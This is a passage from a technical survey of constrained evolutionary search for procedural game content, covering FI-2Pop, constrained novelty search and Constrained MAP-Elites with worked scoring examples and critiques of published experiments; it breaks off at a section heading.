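*Towards a Generic Framework for Automated Video Game Level Creation* (Sorenson and Pasquier, 2010) describes an early application of FI-2Pop to level design. It builds platform levels in the style of *Super Mario Bros.* from blocks, pipes, holes, staircases, platforms and enemies. Each constraint has a function that returns zero if the level satisfies the constraint and a positive number otherwise. One function counts elements that overlap when they should not, and another counts the places where a player would get stuck because no platform is within jumping range. When these functions sum to zero, the level moves to the feasible population, where the objective rewards alternation between hard and easy stretches.

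The two platform levels that Sorenson and Pasquier present took 892 and 3,119 generations to evolve, and each took less than half an hour on a laptop. Their results show that FI-2Pop is workable for levels, but they did not compare it with another algorithm, so they did not show that it is better than a penalty. *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (2025) still calls FI-2Pop particularly effective for game content that must meet hard constraints such as playability.

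The infeasible population can only improve if its feasibility score distinguishes nearly feasible solutions from those far from feasible. *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022) criticises scores that depend only on the number of violated constraints, and proposes a variant of FI-2Pop that uses a surrogate. Under such scores, a level whose only fault is a gap one tile too wide ties with a level whose only fault is a gap ten tiles too wide. Sorenson and Pasquier avoided such ties in a second game, a top-down adventure. If no path leads from the start to the exit, the penalty is the shortest distance between the areas reachable from each.

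A graded score can still rank an infeasible solution above a feasible one. In *Constrained Surprise Search for Content Generation*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis evolved pairs of weapons for a shooting game and tested them in simulated matches between two computer players. A pair is feasible if the weapons are balanced, the match reaches 20 kills, and at most one player death is self-inflicted. The score for infeasible pairs adds measures of balance, effectiveness and safety, even where a measure is already past its threshold. A match with 19 kills and no self-inflicted deaths gets 0.95 for effectiveness and 1 for safety, which add up to 1.95. A match with 20 kills and one self-inflicted death gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, although only this match meets both requirements. Separate populations limit the effect of this error because the feasible pair never competes with the infeasible one on this score.

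### Four ways to search for varied maps

Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, compared separate populations with rejection on maps for strategy games. They wanted maps that were playable and varied, so they used novelty search, which replaces the objective with a reward for being different. The novelty of a map i is

ρ(i) = (1/k) · Σ d(i, μ_j), summed over j = 1, …, k,

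where μ_1 to μ_k are the k maps most similar to i, taken from the current population and from a list of earlier novel maps. The distance d is the share of tiles that differ between two maps, and k is 20.

A designer could penalise an infeasible map by reducing its novelty, but it is unclear whether the distance between a feasible map and an infeasible neighbour should also change. Separate populations avoid this problem because each map is compared only with maps of the same feasibility status.

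The study covers four methods:

- Unconstrained novelty search uses one population and ignores feasibility.
- Minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, also uses one population but gives every infeasible map a novelty of zero. This amounts to rejection once a feasible map exists. Until then all maps have the same score, and the search is random.
- Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) selects feasible maps for novelty and infeasible ones for closeness to feasibility.
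- Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) selects for novelty in both populations, measuring it separately in each.

Comparing FINS with FI2NS separates two possible benefits of an infeasible population. Both methods retain infeasible maps, but only FINS guides them towards feasibility.

### Scoring an unplayable map

Each map is a grid of passable tiles, impassable tiles, player bases and resources. Players collect resources and attack one another's bases, so every base needs a passable route to every other base and to every resource. A repair step corrects the number of bases and resources after crossover, which leaves these connections as the only constraint under test. The distance from feasibility is

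f_inf = u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (R·B),

where B is the number of bases, R is the number of resources, u_b is the number of base pairs without a connecting route, and u_r is the number of base–resource pairs without one. A feasible map has f_inf = 0.

For example, a wall might divide a small map so that one base is with three resources and the other base is with one. Each pair of bases counts once, so u_b = 1 and the first term is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. The first base cannot reach one resource and the second cannot reach three, so u_r = 4. There are 4 × 2 = 8 base–resource pairs, so the second term is 4/8 = 0.5 and f_inf = 1. If a mutation opens a gap in the wall, f_inf drops to zero and the map moves to the feasible population.

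*Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013), which reports an earlier version of the study, makes clear that each pair of bases counts once. Counting each pair in both directions would double the first term and raise the total to 1.5. That version also halves the resource term, which would give this map a score of 0.75.

The formula counts missing connections rather than the changes needed to restore them. Walls one and three tiles thick get the same score if they separate the same bases and resources, although the thicker wall takes more mutations to breach. Michalewicz's overfull knapsacks had a similar problem, since a smaller excess weight could be harder to remove than a larger one.

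### Finding the first feasible map

Liapis and colleagues used three map sizes. They generated a million random maps of each size to see how rare feasible ones are.

| Size | Tiles | Bases | Resources | Feasible maps per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 × 8 | 2 | 4–10 | 30,000 |
| Medium | 12 × 12 | 4 | 8–20 | 852 |
| Large | 16 × 16 | 2–10 | 4–30 | 10 |

In the main experiments, each run had 100 maps in total, either in one population or split between two, and lasted 100 generations. A random starting population of small maps contains about three feasible maps on average, but only about one in a thousand starting populations of large maps contains any.

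Liapis and colleagues ran each method 50 times with crossover and a 1 per cent chance of mutation, and 50 times with mutation alone. The results below are for large maps. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two feasible maps in the final population.

| Method | Successful runs, crossover | First feasible generation, crossover | Diversity, crossover | Successful runs, mutation | First feasible generation, mutation | Diversity, mutation |
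|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained novelty search | 34 | 53.7 | 0 | 50 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Minimal criteria novelty search | 7 | 43.3 | 0.176 | 50 | 20.4 | 0.540 |
| FINS | 50 | 8.5 | 0.361 | 50 | 6.2 | 0.544 |
| FI2NS | 30 | 60.5 | 0.293 | 50 | 17.1 | 0.523 |

With crossover, only FINS found a feasible map in every run. FI2NS also has a separate infeasible population, but it succeeded less often than unconstrained novelty search. FINS's advantage therefore came from selecting infeasible maps by f_inf, not from storing them separately. The 2013 experiments ran each method 20 times and had the same pattern. FINS succeeded in all 20 runs, unconstrained novelty search in 14, FI2NS in 11 and minimal criteria novelty search in three.

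Minimal criteria novelty search, which rejects infeasible maps, did little better than random sampling. When ten maps per million are feasible, 10,000 random draws, about as many maps as one run produces, would find a feasible map roughly one time in ten, or in about five of 50 runs. The search succeeded in seven. On medium maps it failed in seven of 50 runs, although 10,000 random draws should contain eight or nine feasible maps. Breeding without guidance was probably worse than random draws because crossover mostly reshuffles tiles from the same starting maps.

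Mutation removes most of this difficulty. It changes between 5 and 20 per cent of a map's tiles and can make an impassable tile passable, so even an unguided search eventually opens the missing routes. With mutation, all four methods succeeded in every run. FINS was still the fastest, leading minimal criteria novelty search by about 14 generations, or some 1,400 maps. The difference is negligible if checking a map takes a millisecond, but it matters if each check needs a long simulation.

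### When the infeasible population increases variety

Unconstrained novelty search had a diversity of 0 because it failed to keep feasible maps. It often found one and lost it in the next generation, since its score did not reward feasibility. It ended with an average of 0.1 feasible large maps with crossover and 0.2 with mutation, too few to compare with one another.

Among the other methods, the infeasible population that gave the most diverse results with crossover depended on map size. On large maps, FINS had the highest diversity because it found feasible maps early and had more time to diversify them. On medium maps, where all 50 runs of both methods succeeded, FI2NS reached a diversity of 0.481, compared with 0.418 for FINS and 0.299 for minimal criteria novelty search. Liapis and colleagues think that novelty among infeasible maps leads the search to separate parts of the feasible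 region. FINS instead pushes infeasible maps towards the nearest part.

One experiment supports this explanation. When Liapis and colleagues added one hand-made feasible map to the starting population of large maps, FI2NS rose from 0.293 to 0.431 with crossover, while FINS stayed at 0.360. Minimal criteria novelty search also improved, but only to 0.274. Guidance towards feasibility is therefore most useful when no feasible solution is known. If the designer can supply one, an infeasible population that explores widely may be the better choice.

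With mutation alone, the infeasible population added almost no variety. On large maps, FINS and minimal criteria novelty search had nearly the same diversity (0.544 and 0.540), but minimal criteria novelty search ended with about twice as many feasible maps, 32 against 16. With the hand-made starting map, it was also slightly more diverse, at 0.490 against 0.472 for FINS and 0.467 for FI2NS. If mutation often restores feasibility, a second population may thus add little beyond a faster start.

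The diversity figures need some caution because they are based on tile-by-tile comparisons, in which a map and its mirror image can differ in many tiles even though they play identically. Liapis and colleagues warn that the high diversity found with mutation may be an artefact of this measure, since mutation changes tiles directly while crossover copies whole areas from the parents.

Splitting the population can also leave few feasible solutions. In FINS and FI2NS, feasible parents produced at least half of all offspring, even when very few feasible maps existed. Without this boost, FI2NS ended its crossover runs on large maps with an average of 1.2 feasible maps instead of 44, and its diversity was 0.036 instead of 0.293. Kimbrough and colleagues' version of FI-2Pop has a similar safeguard, producing 50 offspring from each population every generation.

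Small total populations remain a problem even with the boost. In runs with 20 or 50 maps, FINS was significantly more diverse than minimal criteria novelty search in only one of 12 comparisons, and FI2NS in three. Larger populations helped all methods. In the 2013 study, with 500 maps and crossover, FI2NS found feasible large maps in all 20 runs and reached a diversity of 0.49, compared with 0.47 for FINS.

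Liapis and colleagues chose FINS with crossover for Sentient Sketchbook, a tool that suggests alternative maps while a designer draws. The suggestions have to appear almost immediately, so finding playable maps quickly matters more than the extra variety of FI2NS. The tool can produce playable suggestions even when the designer's sketch is still unplayable.

Playable here means only that the routes exist, so a map with no impassable tiles always passes, just as a level with no bullets is always survivable. In another experiment, Liapis and colleagues started with a population of such open maps. Minimal criteria novelty search with crossover still had 97 feasible large maps out of 100 at the end, mostly because few walls had appeared. Selection on f_inf doesn't discourage open maps either, since replacing a wall with a passable tile can never increase the score.

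## Constrained MAP-Elites: two populations in every cell

Constrained MAP-Elites gives every cell of the archive its own feasible and infeasible populations, whereas FI-2Pop has one pair for the whole run. Khalifa and colleagues introduced Constrained MAP-Elites in 2018 to generate bullet hell levels, and later studies applied it to platform games, dungeons and spaceships.

With two populations, an infeasible solution that is alone in its cell is no longer mistaken for an elite. It can still be a parent, but a feasible solution doesn't have to beat it to enter the cell, and users can ignore it when counting results.

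### How the algorithm works

In the 2018 experiment, the algorithm started with 100 random levels, tested each with an artificial player and placed them in the archive. Each generation then added 100 levels:

1. Pick a cell at random and choose a parent from it by rank selection, which sorts the candidates by score and gives those near the top a better chance.
2. In 70 per cent of cases, choose a second parent in the same way and combine the two by crossover. Otherwise, mutate a single parent. Parents stay in the archive.
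3. Let the artificial player play the new level, which yields its objective, its descriptors and the results of the constraint tests.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptors. Put the level in the feasible population of that cell if it satisfies every constraint, and in the infeasible population if not.
5. After 100 new levels, trim every cell that holds more than 50. The limit covers both populations together. The worst infeasible levels go first, and feasible ones go only when no infeasible levels are left.

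Rank selection depends on the order of the scores, not their size. In a simple version with three candidates, their chances of selection are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, whether they score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. A level that scores far above the others in its cell therefore cannot become the only one that breeds.

Offspring can land in a different cell from their parents, in the other population, or both. Suppose a mutation removes a source of bullets from a feasible level. The offspring's bullets cover less of the screen, so the new level belongs in a neighbouring cell. If it also has too few bullets to satisfy the constraints, it joins the infeasible population there. A later mutation may add bullets elsewhere and produce a feasible level in a third cell.

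The shared limit affects how long infeasible levels survive. If a cell holds 30 feasible and 20 infeasible levels and five more feasible ones arrive, it discards the five worst infeasible levels, leaving 35 and 15. Once a cell has 50 feasible levels, it discards every infeasible newcomer at the end of the generation, just as outright rejection would. Infeasible levels therefore last longest in cells where feasible ones are rare, which is where they are most useful to the search. In cells full of feasible levels, however, the algorithm no longer searches along the feasible boundary, which Kimbrough and colleagues saw as a strength of FI-2Pop.

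Khalifa and colleagues do not mention FI-2Pop's ban on mating between the populations or specify whether rank selection sorts a cell's two populations together or separately. Anyone who reimplements the algorithm has to choose between these rankings, because the two populations use different scores. In a joint ranking, an infeasible level with a score of 1 would come before a feasible one with 0.8.

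### The Talakat experiment

Talakat is a language for describing bullet hell levels. A script defines a boss and a set of spawners, which are invisible objects that release bullets or more spawners. The boss loses one point of health per frame whatever the player does, so the player wins by staying alive until its health runs out. The algorithm stores each level as 11 lists of 23 whole numbers, which a grammar translates into a script.

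Spawners can release other spawners, so a short script can produce millions of them in a fraction of a second. Khalifa and colleagues first tried plain MAP-Elites, but simulating such scripts took so long that the search could not explore the archive in a reasonable time. One of the two constraints therefore caps the number of spawners.

The problem was computing time, and a cap combined with outright rejection might also have solved it. Khalifa and colleagues report no run with that combination, so the experiment does not show how much the infeasible populations contributed.

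The archive has three descriptors, each with eleven values from 0 to 10:

- Entropy measures how irregular the player's inputs are. In practice it rises with the number of times the player changes direction, stops or starts moving.
- Risk counts the squares of a screen grid around the player that contain bullets.
- Distribution is the same count for the whole screen.

The artificial player uses A* search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and follows the most promising one. It scores positions mainly on survival, but also on whether it could stand still safely for the next few frames and how close it is to the emptiest part of the screen. To limit the player's dexterity, Khalifa and colleagues made it repeat actions for a random number of frames, with a standard deviation of 10, 6 or 2 frames for low, medium and high dexterity. To limit its strategy, they gave it 40, 60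 or 80 milliseconds of computing time per frame. Combining these settings gives nine players, and the algorithm ran once for 24 hours with each.

Most levels in the starting population were probably unsurvivable, but the number that the player survived to the end grew during the runs. The run with the high-dexterity, high-strategy player completed about 180 generations, and the run with the low-dexterity, low-strategy player about 1,700. At 100 levels per generation, they generated roughly 18,000 and 170,000 levels. The slower run, with 180 generations, averaged fewer than 14 new levels for each of the 1,331 cells, so the limit of 50 can have mattered only in crowded cells.

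The more dexterous players survived levels with clearly higher entropy, and Khalifa and colleagues conclude that levels from the high-dexterity runs with entropy above 5 would probably be too hard for a low-dexterity player. Thinking time made no noticeable difference to any of the three descriptors. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its settings may have been too close together, or that strategy affects levels in ways the descriptors do not capture.

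The run with medium dexterity and medium strategy produced far fewer high-scoring levels than the others, although neither setting was extreme. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the population may have failed to mutate favourably, but they do not know the cause. Each player had only one run, so bad luck is a plausible explanation, and small differences between the other eight runs deserve little weight.

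### Survival and the ten-bullet rule

The second constraint applies the ten-bullet rule to more than half of the frames. Without it, an empty level would have a perfect survival score and permanently hold the cell with the lowest entropy, risk and distribution. Levels with a few stray bullets could take the neighbouring cells in the same way. A single-archive search would still find denser levels, because these sparse levels could not enter the cells for crowded screens, but part of its map would be filled with worthless levels.

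The rule also excludes some levels that a designer may want. Khalifa and colleagues say that MAP-Elites could find, for example, a level with very few bullets that still demands a lot of movement. The rule makes such a level infeasible if it has fewer than ten bullets.

The rule covers only the number of bullets and the share of frames. In a level of 3,000 frames, 1,499 could be empty. The bullets may also be slow, sit in one corner or move away from the player. Such a level scores 1 if the player survives, the same as a good level. Once a cell has 50 levels with perfect scores, selection on the objective stops in that cell.

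Khalifa and colleagues do not examine whether their search used this loophole, but the reported risk values are consistent with it. In every run, far fewer of the survived levels had a risk of 3 than a risk of 1, on a scale that goes up to 10. Khalifa and colleagues think that risk may be a good measure of difficulty, because levels with bullets close to the player are harder to survive. But the pattern would also appear if many levels satisfied the ten-bullet rule with bullets that stayed away from the player.

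The player's behaviour may also explain the low risk, because the player prefers positions near the emptiest part of the screen. A skilled player may therefore have low risk even in a dangerous level. The distribution values do not show which explanation is correct. They were spread fairly evenly among the survived levels, so bullets covered much of the screen in many of them, but even a crowded screen can have a permanently safe corner.

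A safe area can be acceptable, because finding safe spots is part of the genre. One generated level opens with an empty screen and then fills the left side with bullets, so the player has to reach the right side before they block the way. If the player started on the right, the same bullets would still satisfy the constraint but pose no threat.

A simple test would be to replay the levels that the original player survived with a player that never moves. Any level that this second player survives needs no dodging, however many bullets it has. The study reports no such test. Users can avoid some of these levels by looking only at cells with high entropy, but entropy reflects the moves the original player made, some of which may have been unnecessary.

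### A misleading score for infeasible levels

The score for infeasible levels is survival, which is 1 if the player reaches the end, multiplied by the share of frames with bullets. An empty level has no bullets, so it scores 0, which removes the worst exploit. The score still has several weaknesses as a guide to feasibility, which these invented levels illustrate.

| Infeasible level | Survival | Frames with any bullets | Frames with at least ten | Score |
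|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless bullet is always on the screen | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Twelve bullets appear in bursts | 1 | 49% | 49% | 0.49 |
| Twelve bullets are always on the screen, but they kill the player halfway through, and there is one spawner too many | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| The same, with a thousand spawners too many | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The level with bursts needs only slightly longer bursts to become feasible, but the level with a single bullet scores twice as high. This is because the score counts frames with any bullets, whereas the constraint counts frames with at least ten. The score also doesn't depend on the number of spawners, so a level just over the cap ties with one far over it. Selection therefore doesn't guide levels toward the spawner cap, which Khalifa and colleagues needed to keep the search's computation manageable.

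Unlike in FI-2Pop, selection among infeasible levels also rewards survival, and the easiest way to improve survival is to use fewer or less dangerous bullets. This can push the infeasible population away from the ten-bullet rule. But an infeasible level that the player survives is also more likely to have feasible offspring that the player survives. Rewarding survival may therefore have helped the search, but testing this would require a comparison with a score based on violations.

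### Mario scenes and the mechanics they use

*Intentional Computational Level Design* replaced the bullet counts with yes-or-no descriptors. It generated scenes, which are short sections of *Super Mario Bros.*, by combining 14 vertical slices from the original game. Each descriptor records whether the artificial player used one mechanic, such as a long jump, stomping on an enemy or collecting a coin. Eight mechanics make 256 cells, and each cell holds one feasible scene and up to 20 infeasible ones.

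The only constraint is that an A* player reaches the end of the scene. If it doesn't, the scene's feasibility score is the share of the distance the player covers, so a scene that stops the player three quarters of the way through scores 0.75. Among feasible scenes, the objective favours simple ones, with few kinds of tile and few abrupt changes from one tile to the next.

Over 1,000 iterations, the algorithm found scenes that ranged from using none of the mechanics to all eight. The scene with no mechanics was a flat floor without enemies or coins. It is as empty as a level without bullets, but it does no harm here because it fills only the cell for scenes that use no mechanics.

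In the other scenes, a descriptor shows only that the player used a mechanic once, not that the scene requires it. The scene with all eight mechanics recorded has enemies and a mushroom, yet a player can run along the top of the blocks without meeting any enemy. To guarantee that a scene requires a mechanic, the algorithm would have to check every possible way of finishing the scene, which *Intentional Computational Level Design* considers impractical even for this game.

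The same study tried to impose the requirement directly, using FI-2Pop without an archive. In one method, a scene was feasible if an ordinary player finished it and a handicapped player did not. In a scene meant to require running, the handicapped player walked forward at once and died when a flying enemy landed on it. But a patient player could wait for the enemy to land and then walk to the end. The constraint tested only whether one particular player failed, so a scene could satisfy it without requiring running.

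The artificial player also behaved differently between attempts, so the same scene could be feasible in one generation and infeasible in the next. The study therefore retested scenes and kept each scene's lowest result. This removes some scenes that pass by luck, but it also removes a sound scene if the player makes a mistake.

### Mech-Elites and the limits of the test player

In *Mech-Elites*, Charity, Green and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to four games from a general framework for video game research. They wanted simple levels for tutorials and used one yes-or-no descriptor for each game mechanic. The games are a dungeon game based on *Zelda*; Solarfox, in which the player collects objects under fire; Plants, in which plants hold back zombies; and RealPortals, in which the player crosses water by teleporting.

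The constraint score has two parts. The first rewards levels that the artificial player finishes in close to 70 time steps, a target chosen so that levels are neither too short to show their mechanics nor too long for a tutorial. If the player loses, this part falls to a quarter of its value. The second checks whether a player that does nothing survives until the target time in at least three of five attempts, which keeps levels friendly to beginners. This check does not apply to RealPortals because an idle player cannot die there.

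| Game | Mechanics | Possible cells | Occupied cells | Cells with a feasible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 8 | 256 | 55 | 25 |
| Solarfox | 10 | 1,024 | 52 | 10 |
| Plants | 7 | 128 | 31 | 14 |
| RealPortals | 35 | About 34 billion | 6,966 | 231 |

Rejecting infeasible levels outright would hide the gap between the last two columns, because cells with only infeasible levels would be as empty as cells where the search found nothing. In 30 Zelda cells, the search found levels with the right combination of mechanics, but none that satisfied the constraints. It found no levels in the remaining 201 cells, so those combinations may themselves be rare or impossible.

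Charity and colleagues point out that their constraints can admit a level that nobody can win. With a threshold of 0.1, a won level qualifies if the player finishes within ten steps of the target, and a lost one qualifies if the player dies within about two steps of it. These figures assume that passing the idle test is a separate requirement. The printed formula instead adds the two parts together, so an idle score of 1 would exceed the threshold on its own.

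One of the feasible Plants levels is unwinnable, because the zombies inevitably reach the villager. The target time, meant to keep tutorials short, may have encouraged such levels by scoring some losses higher than wins. A win in Plants takes 1,000 game ticks. If a tick is the same as a time step, a win is 930 steps from the target and scores 1/930, or about 0.001, while a loss two steps from the target scores 0.25/2 = 0.125.

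RealPortals shows how the test player's ability can shape an archive. Hardly any of its feasible levels involve teleporting, the feature that gives the game its name, and none require it. The level with the most recorded mechanics, 16 of 35, can be won by taking two steps to the right. Charity and colleagues explain that no available player reliably beats the game's original levels. The constraint favours levels that the player can win, and the simplest way to get them is to leave out the obstacles that make teleporting necessary.

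The objective, which rewards uniform tiles, also contributed to the emptiness. Charity and colleagues suspect it is why Zelda levels became wide open spaces instead of mazes, and why most RealPortals levels have no water. Since both the constraint and the objective favour simple levels, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Running the same search with a stronger player would show how much of the simplicity comes from the constraint.

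### Dungeon rooms that adapt to a designer

*Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2019) adds the algorithm to the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer, a tool that suggests rooms while a person draws one. The user picks two descriptors at a time, such as symmetry and the number of corridors and chambers, and can change them during the search. The initial population is 1,000 mutated copies of the user's room, and later edits enter the archive as new solutions. Edits also change the objective, because it compares each candidate's balance of enemies, treasures and spaces with that of the current design.

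This version breeds the two populations separately, as FI-2Pop does. In each generation it draws five parents from each population by tournament, which means picking a few candidates at random and taking the best. Each cell holds at most 25 rooms.

The feasibility score for the reachability constraint is the number of floor tiles that a player cannot reach. *Persona-driven Dominant/Submissive Map (PDSM) Generation for Tutorials* (2022) uses a similar score for tutorial maps, the fraction of non-wall tiles that are reachable. If 80 of 100 non-wall tiles are reachable, the map scores 0.8. Opening a passage to the other 20 raises the score to 1, but so does turning them all into wall. Turning only ten into wall already raises it to 80/90, or about 0.89. Filling in cut-off areas one tile at a time is therefore an easy way to make a map feasible, and it produces smaller maps that are fully playable.

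The linearity descriptor shows how much the exact wording of a constraint matters. A room's linearity is higher when fewer paths connect its doors, and Alvarez and colleagues note that it can also be high when no path connects them. The reachability constraint excludes such rooms if it requires every floor tile to be reachable from every door. If each tile only has to be reachable from some door, a wall can split the room into two halves with a door each. The room then satisfies the constraint and gets the highest possible linearity, although nobody can walk from one door to the other. The published descriptions of the constraint do not clearly rule out this second version.

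In a test with a grid of 25 cells, the rooms had an average objective score of 0.872 out of 1. Another run used symmetry as one descriptor and the number of treasure rooms, guard rooms and ambushes as the other. After 7,088 generations, the cell for rooms with the highest values of both descriptors was empty in both populations. The reachability constraint was probably not the reason, since the cell had no infeasible rooms either.

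*Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) compared the algorithm with the tool's earlier search, which had no archive. Across all seven descriptors then available, the archive version covered an average of 36.5 per cent of the descriptor space, against 22.5 per cent for the earlier search. Its average objective score was slightly lower, at 0.89 against 0.92. Both searches used feasible and infeasible populations, so the results show the benefit of the archive but give no evidence about constraint handling.

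Exploration slowed markedly after about 1,000 generations, and Alvarez and colleagues attribute this to the uniform choice of cells. A designer's edits may help to restart it. In *Assessing the Effects of Interacting with MAP-Elites*, Alvarez, Font and colleagues (2021) replayed three recorded design sessions and found an average coverage of 70.9 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent in the earlier experiments with an unchanging room. In one session, half of the space stayed empty until the designer drew a harder room in that region, and the algorithm then began to fill it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the edits changed both the objective and the available parents, and the study did not run the same sessions with adaptation turned off.

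### Predicting the offspring of infeasible solutions

Counting unreachable tiles measures how far a room is from feasibility but not how good it would be once feasible. In *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros instead score an infeasible solution by its predicted likelihood of having feasible offspring with high objective values.

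The algorithm keeps a record for every infeasible parent, with the objective scores of its feasible offspring and the share of its offspring that were feasible. The target for the prediction is

s(x) = p(x) · m(x),

where p(x) is that share and m(x) is the mean score of the feasible offspring. Two variants use the maximum or the minimum instead of the mean. For example, if five of a parent's ten offspring are feasible and have a mean score of 2, the target is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A parent with two feasible offspring out of ten and a mean of 3 gets only 0.6, although its feasible offspring are better.

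A neural network learns to predict this target from a solution's features, so the algorithm can also score solutions that have not reproduced yet. At first every infeasible solution has the same small score, which makes selection uniform. Training starts as soon as one parent has a record and continues throughout the run. After each update, the algorithm rescores the infeasible solutions it generated recently.

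Gallotta and colleagues tested the method on spaceships for the game *Space Engineers*. A ship must contain every required part, such as a cockpit and thrusters, and its blocks must not overlap. The objective rewards ships whose proportions resemble those of ships that players had built. Each method ran 20 times for 50 generations, with these average results for the mean-based variant:

| Method | Best objective score | Average objective score | Coverage |
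|---|---|---|---|
| FI-2Pop | 2.886 | 2.788 | – |
| FI-2Pop with predicted scores | 2.973 | 2.857 | – |
| Constrained MAP-Elites | 2.584 | 1.295 | 6.2% |
| Constrained MAP-Elites with predicted scores | 2.585 | 1.296 | 5.8% |
| The same, choosing the best cells | 2.797 | 1.877 | 4.3% |

In FI-2Pop, predicted scores raised the best result by 3 per cent. The comparison method ranks infeasible ships by the number of constraints they violate, a cruder measure than the total violations that Kimbrough and colleagues used. A graded score might therefore have achieved part of this gain without a neural network. In Constrained MAP-Elites, the predictions made almost no difference to the scores. The variants based on the maximum and the minimum had lower best scores than the ordinary algorithm.

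The large gains in the last row came after a second change, in which the algorithm picked the cells with the highest scores instead of picking cells uniformly. The average objective score rose by 45 per cent, but coverage fell by almost a third, from about 63 of the 1,024 cells to about 44. An average over fewer cells can rise just because the weaker cells are missing. Gallotta and colleagues also did not test the new selection method with the ordinary infeasible score, so the predictions may have contributed little or nothing to the gain.

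To recover the lost coverage, they added a simple learning rule that switches between ways of choosing cells and between the mean, maximum and minimum. It brought coverage back to 6 per cent and kept the best score at 2.753, but the average fell to 1.381. The low coverage is partly due to the descriptors, which are the ratios of a ship's longest side to its middle side and to its shortest side. The second ratio can never be smaller than the first, so half of the grid cannot be filled. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022), a follow-up in which the system learns from a user's choices, starts with 100 larger cells and splits a cell into four when it holds five ships.

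Gallotta and colleagues warn that training the network can take a lot of computation, and that the method works best if infeasible parents often have feasible offspring, since only these offspring provide scores to learn from. The method is therefore less useful when feasible solutions are rare, which is when help is most needed. Feasible maps were extremely rare among the large strategy maps of Liapis and colleagues, so the network might have nothing to learn from there for many generations. Selection among infeasible maps would be random until the first feasible offspring appeared, whereas a count of missing connections could guide it from the start.

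## Separate feasible and infeasible archives in building and structural design

FI-MAP-Elites (Feasible-Infeasible MAP-Elites) keeps feasible and infeasible solutions in two separate archives with one elite per cell, whereas Constrained MAP-Elites keeps a population of each in every cell of a single archive. *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2022) introduced FI-MAP-Elites to generate room layouts for games. A year later, Sfikas and Liapis worked with structural engineers to apply it to concrete shells.

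### How the two archives work

A run opens with a batch of random solutions, which the algorithm sorts into the two archives. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an archive, alternating between feasible and infeasible as long as neither is empty.
2. Pick one of its occupied cells at random and mutate the elite stored there. There is no crossover.
3. Test the offspring against the constraints and measure its descriptors.
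4. Place it in the matching cell of the feasible or the infeasible archive. To replace an occupant, a feasible offspring needs a better objective score and an infeasible one needs a better feasibility score.

Alternation takes half of the parents from each archive, even if one holds far fewer elites. With five feasible elites and 200 infeasible ones, each feasible elite is the parent of one offspring in ten, and each infeasible elite of one in 400. Rare feasible solutions therefore reproduce often, as they did in Liapis and colleagues' novelty search.

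Sfikas and colleagues call FI-MAP-Elites almost equivalent to Constrained MAP-Elites with room for one feasible and one infeasible solution per cell. It differs more from the version that Khalifa and colleagues used for bullet hell levels, where feasible levels gradually pushed infeasible ones out of a full cell. In FI-MAP-Elites, a feasible solution can never displace an infeasible one. The algorithm therefore keeps using half of its evaluations to search from infeasible parents after the feasible archive has filled up, whether or not those parents are still useful.

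Separate archives can also have different descriptors or cell sizes. For example, a designer could give the infeasible archive larger cells, so that fewer infeasible elites are available as parents. The 2022 study used the same grid for both archives and did not test this option.

### Turning eight constraints into one score

The designer describes a layout as a graph, in which each node is a room with a target area and each edge is a door between two rooms. The algorithm then draws the rooms on a plane divided into small tiles, which can be squares, hexagons or the irregular polygons of a Voronoi grid. Each Voronoi tile covers the part of the plane closest to one of a set of scattered points. Mutation can move these points, so a Voronoi grid evolves along with the layout. A scripted repair follows each mutation and makes many layouts feasible before the algorithm tests them.

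A layout must meet eight requirements. If it fails any, the algorithm scores each failed requirement between 0 and 1 and each of the others 1. The feasibility score is the average of all eight scores.

| Requirement | Partial score if the layout fails it |
|---|---|
| All tiles form one connected area | 1 divided by the number of separate areas |
| At least half of the tiles do not touch the border | Share of such tiles, divided by 0.5 |
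| Every room exists | Share of rooms that exist |
| Every room is in one piece | Share of rooms in one piece |
| Rooms with a door between them are neighbours | Share of these pairs that are neighbours |
| Every room has an area error below 0.4 | Average area score of the rooms |
| Doors match the graph, on walls at least 0.5 units long | Share of doors placed correctly |
| Pathways inside rooms are at least 0.5 units wide | Share of pathways that are wide enough |

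The area error of a room is

E = 1 − min(A, A_p) / max(A, A_p),

where A is its actual area and A_p its target. A room's area score is 0 if the room is missing, 1 if E is below 0.4, and (1 − E)/0.6 otherwise. The paper prints this inequality the other way round, which would give full marks to the rooms with the largest errors and is almost certainly a misprint.

For example, a layout might need a central room of 8 square units and four outer rooms of 5, each with a door to the centre. If one outer room has an area of only 2.5, its error is 0.5 and its area score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The average over the five rooms is then 0.97, and the layout's feasibility score is 0.996. If the room has an area of 1, the feasibility score is 0.983. A plain count of satisfied constraints would give both layouts 7/8. The difference in feasibility scores is small, but MAP-Elites keeps the higher-scoring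 layout in a cell regardless of the margin.

A layout with a missing outer room fails five requirements and scores 0.86, since the missing room also has no area, door or neighbour and does not count as being in one piece. This layout may still be easier to fix than one that scores 0.99 because of a single narrow pathway, since the repair script has a step for missing rooms but none for pathways.

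Sfikas and colleagues added the partial scores after preliminary tests. They published no runs with the plain count, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Three grids, 102 experiments

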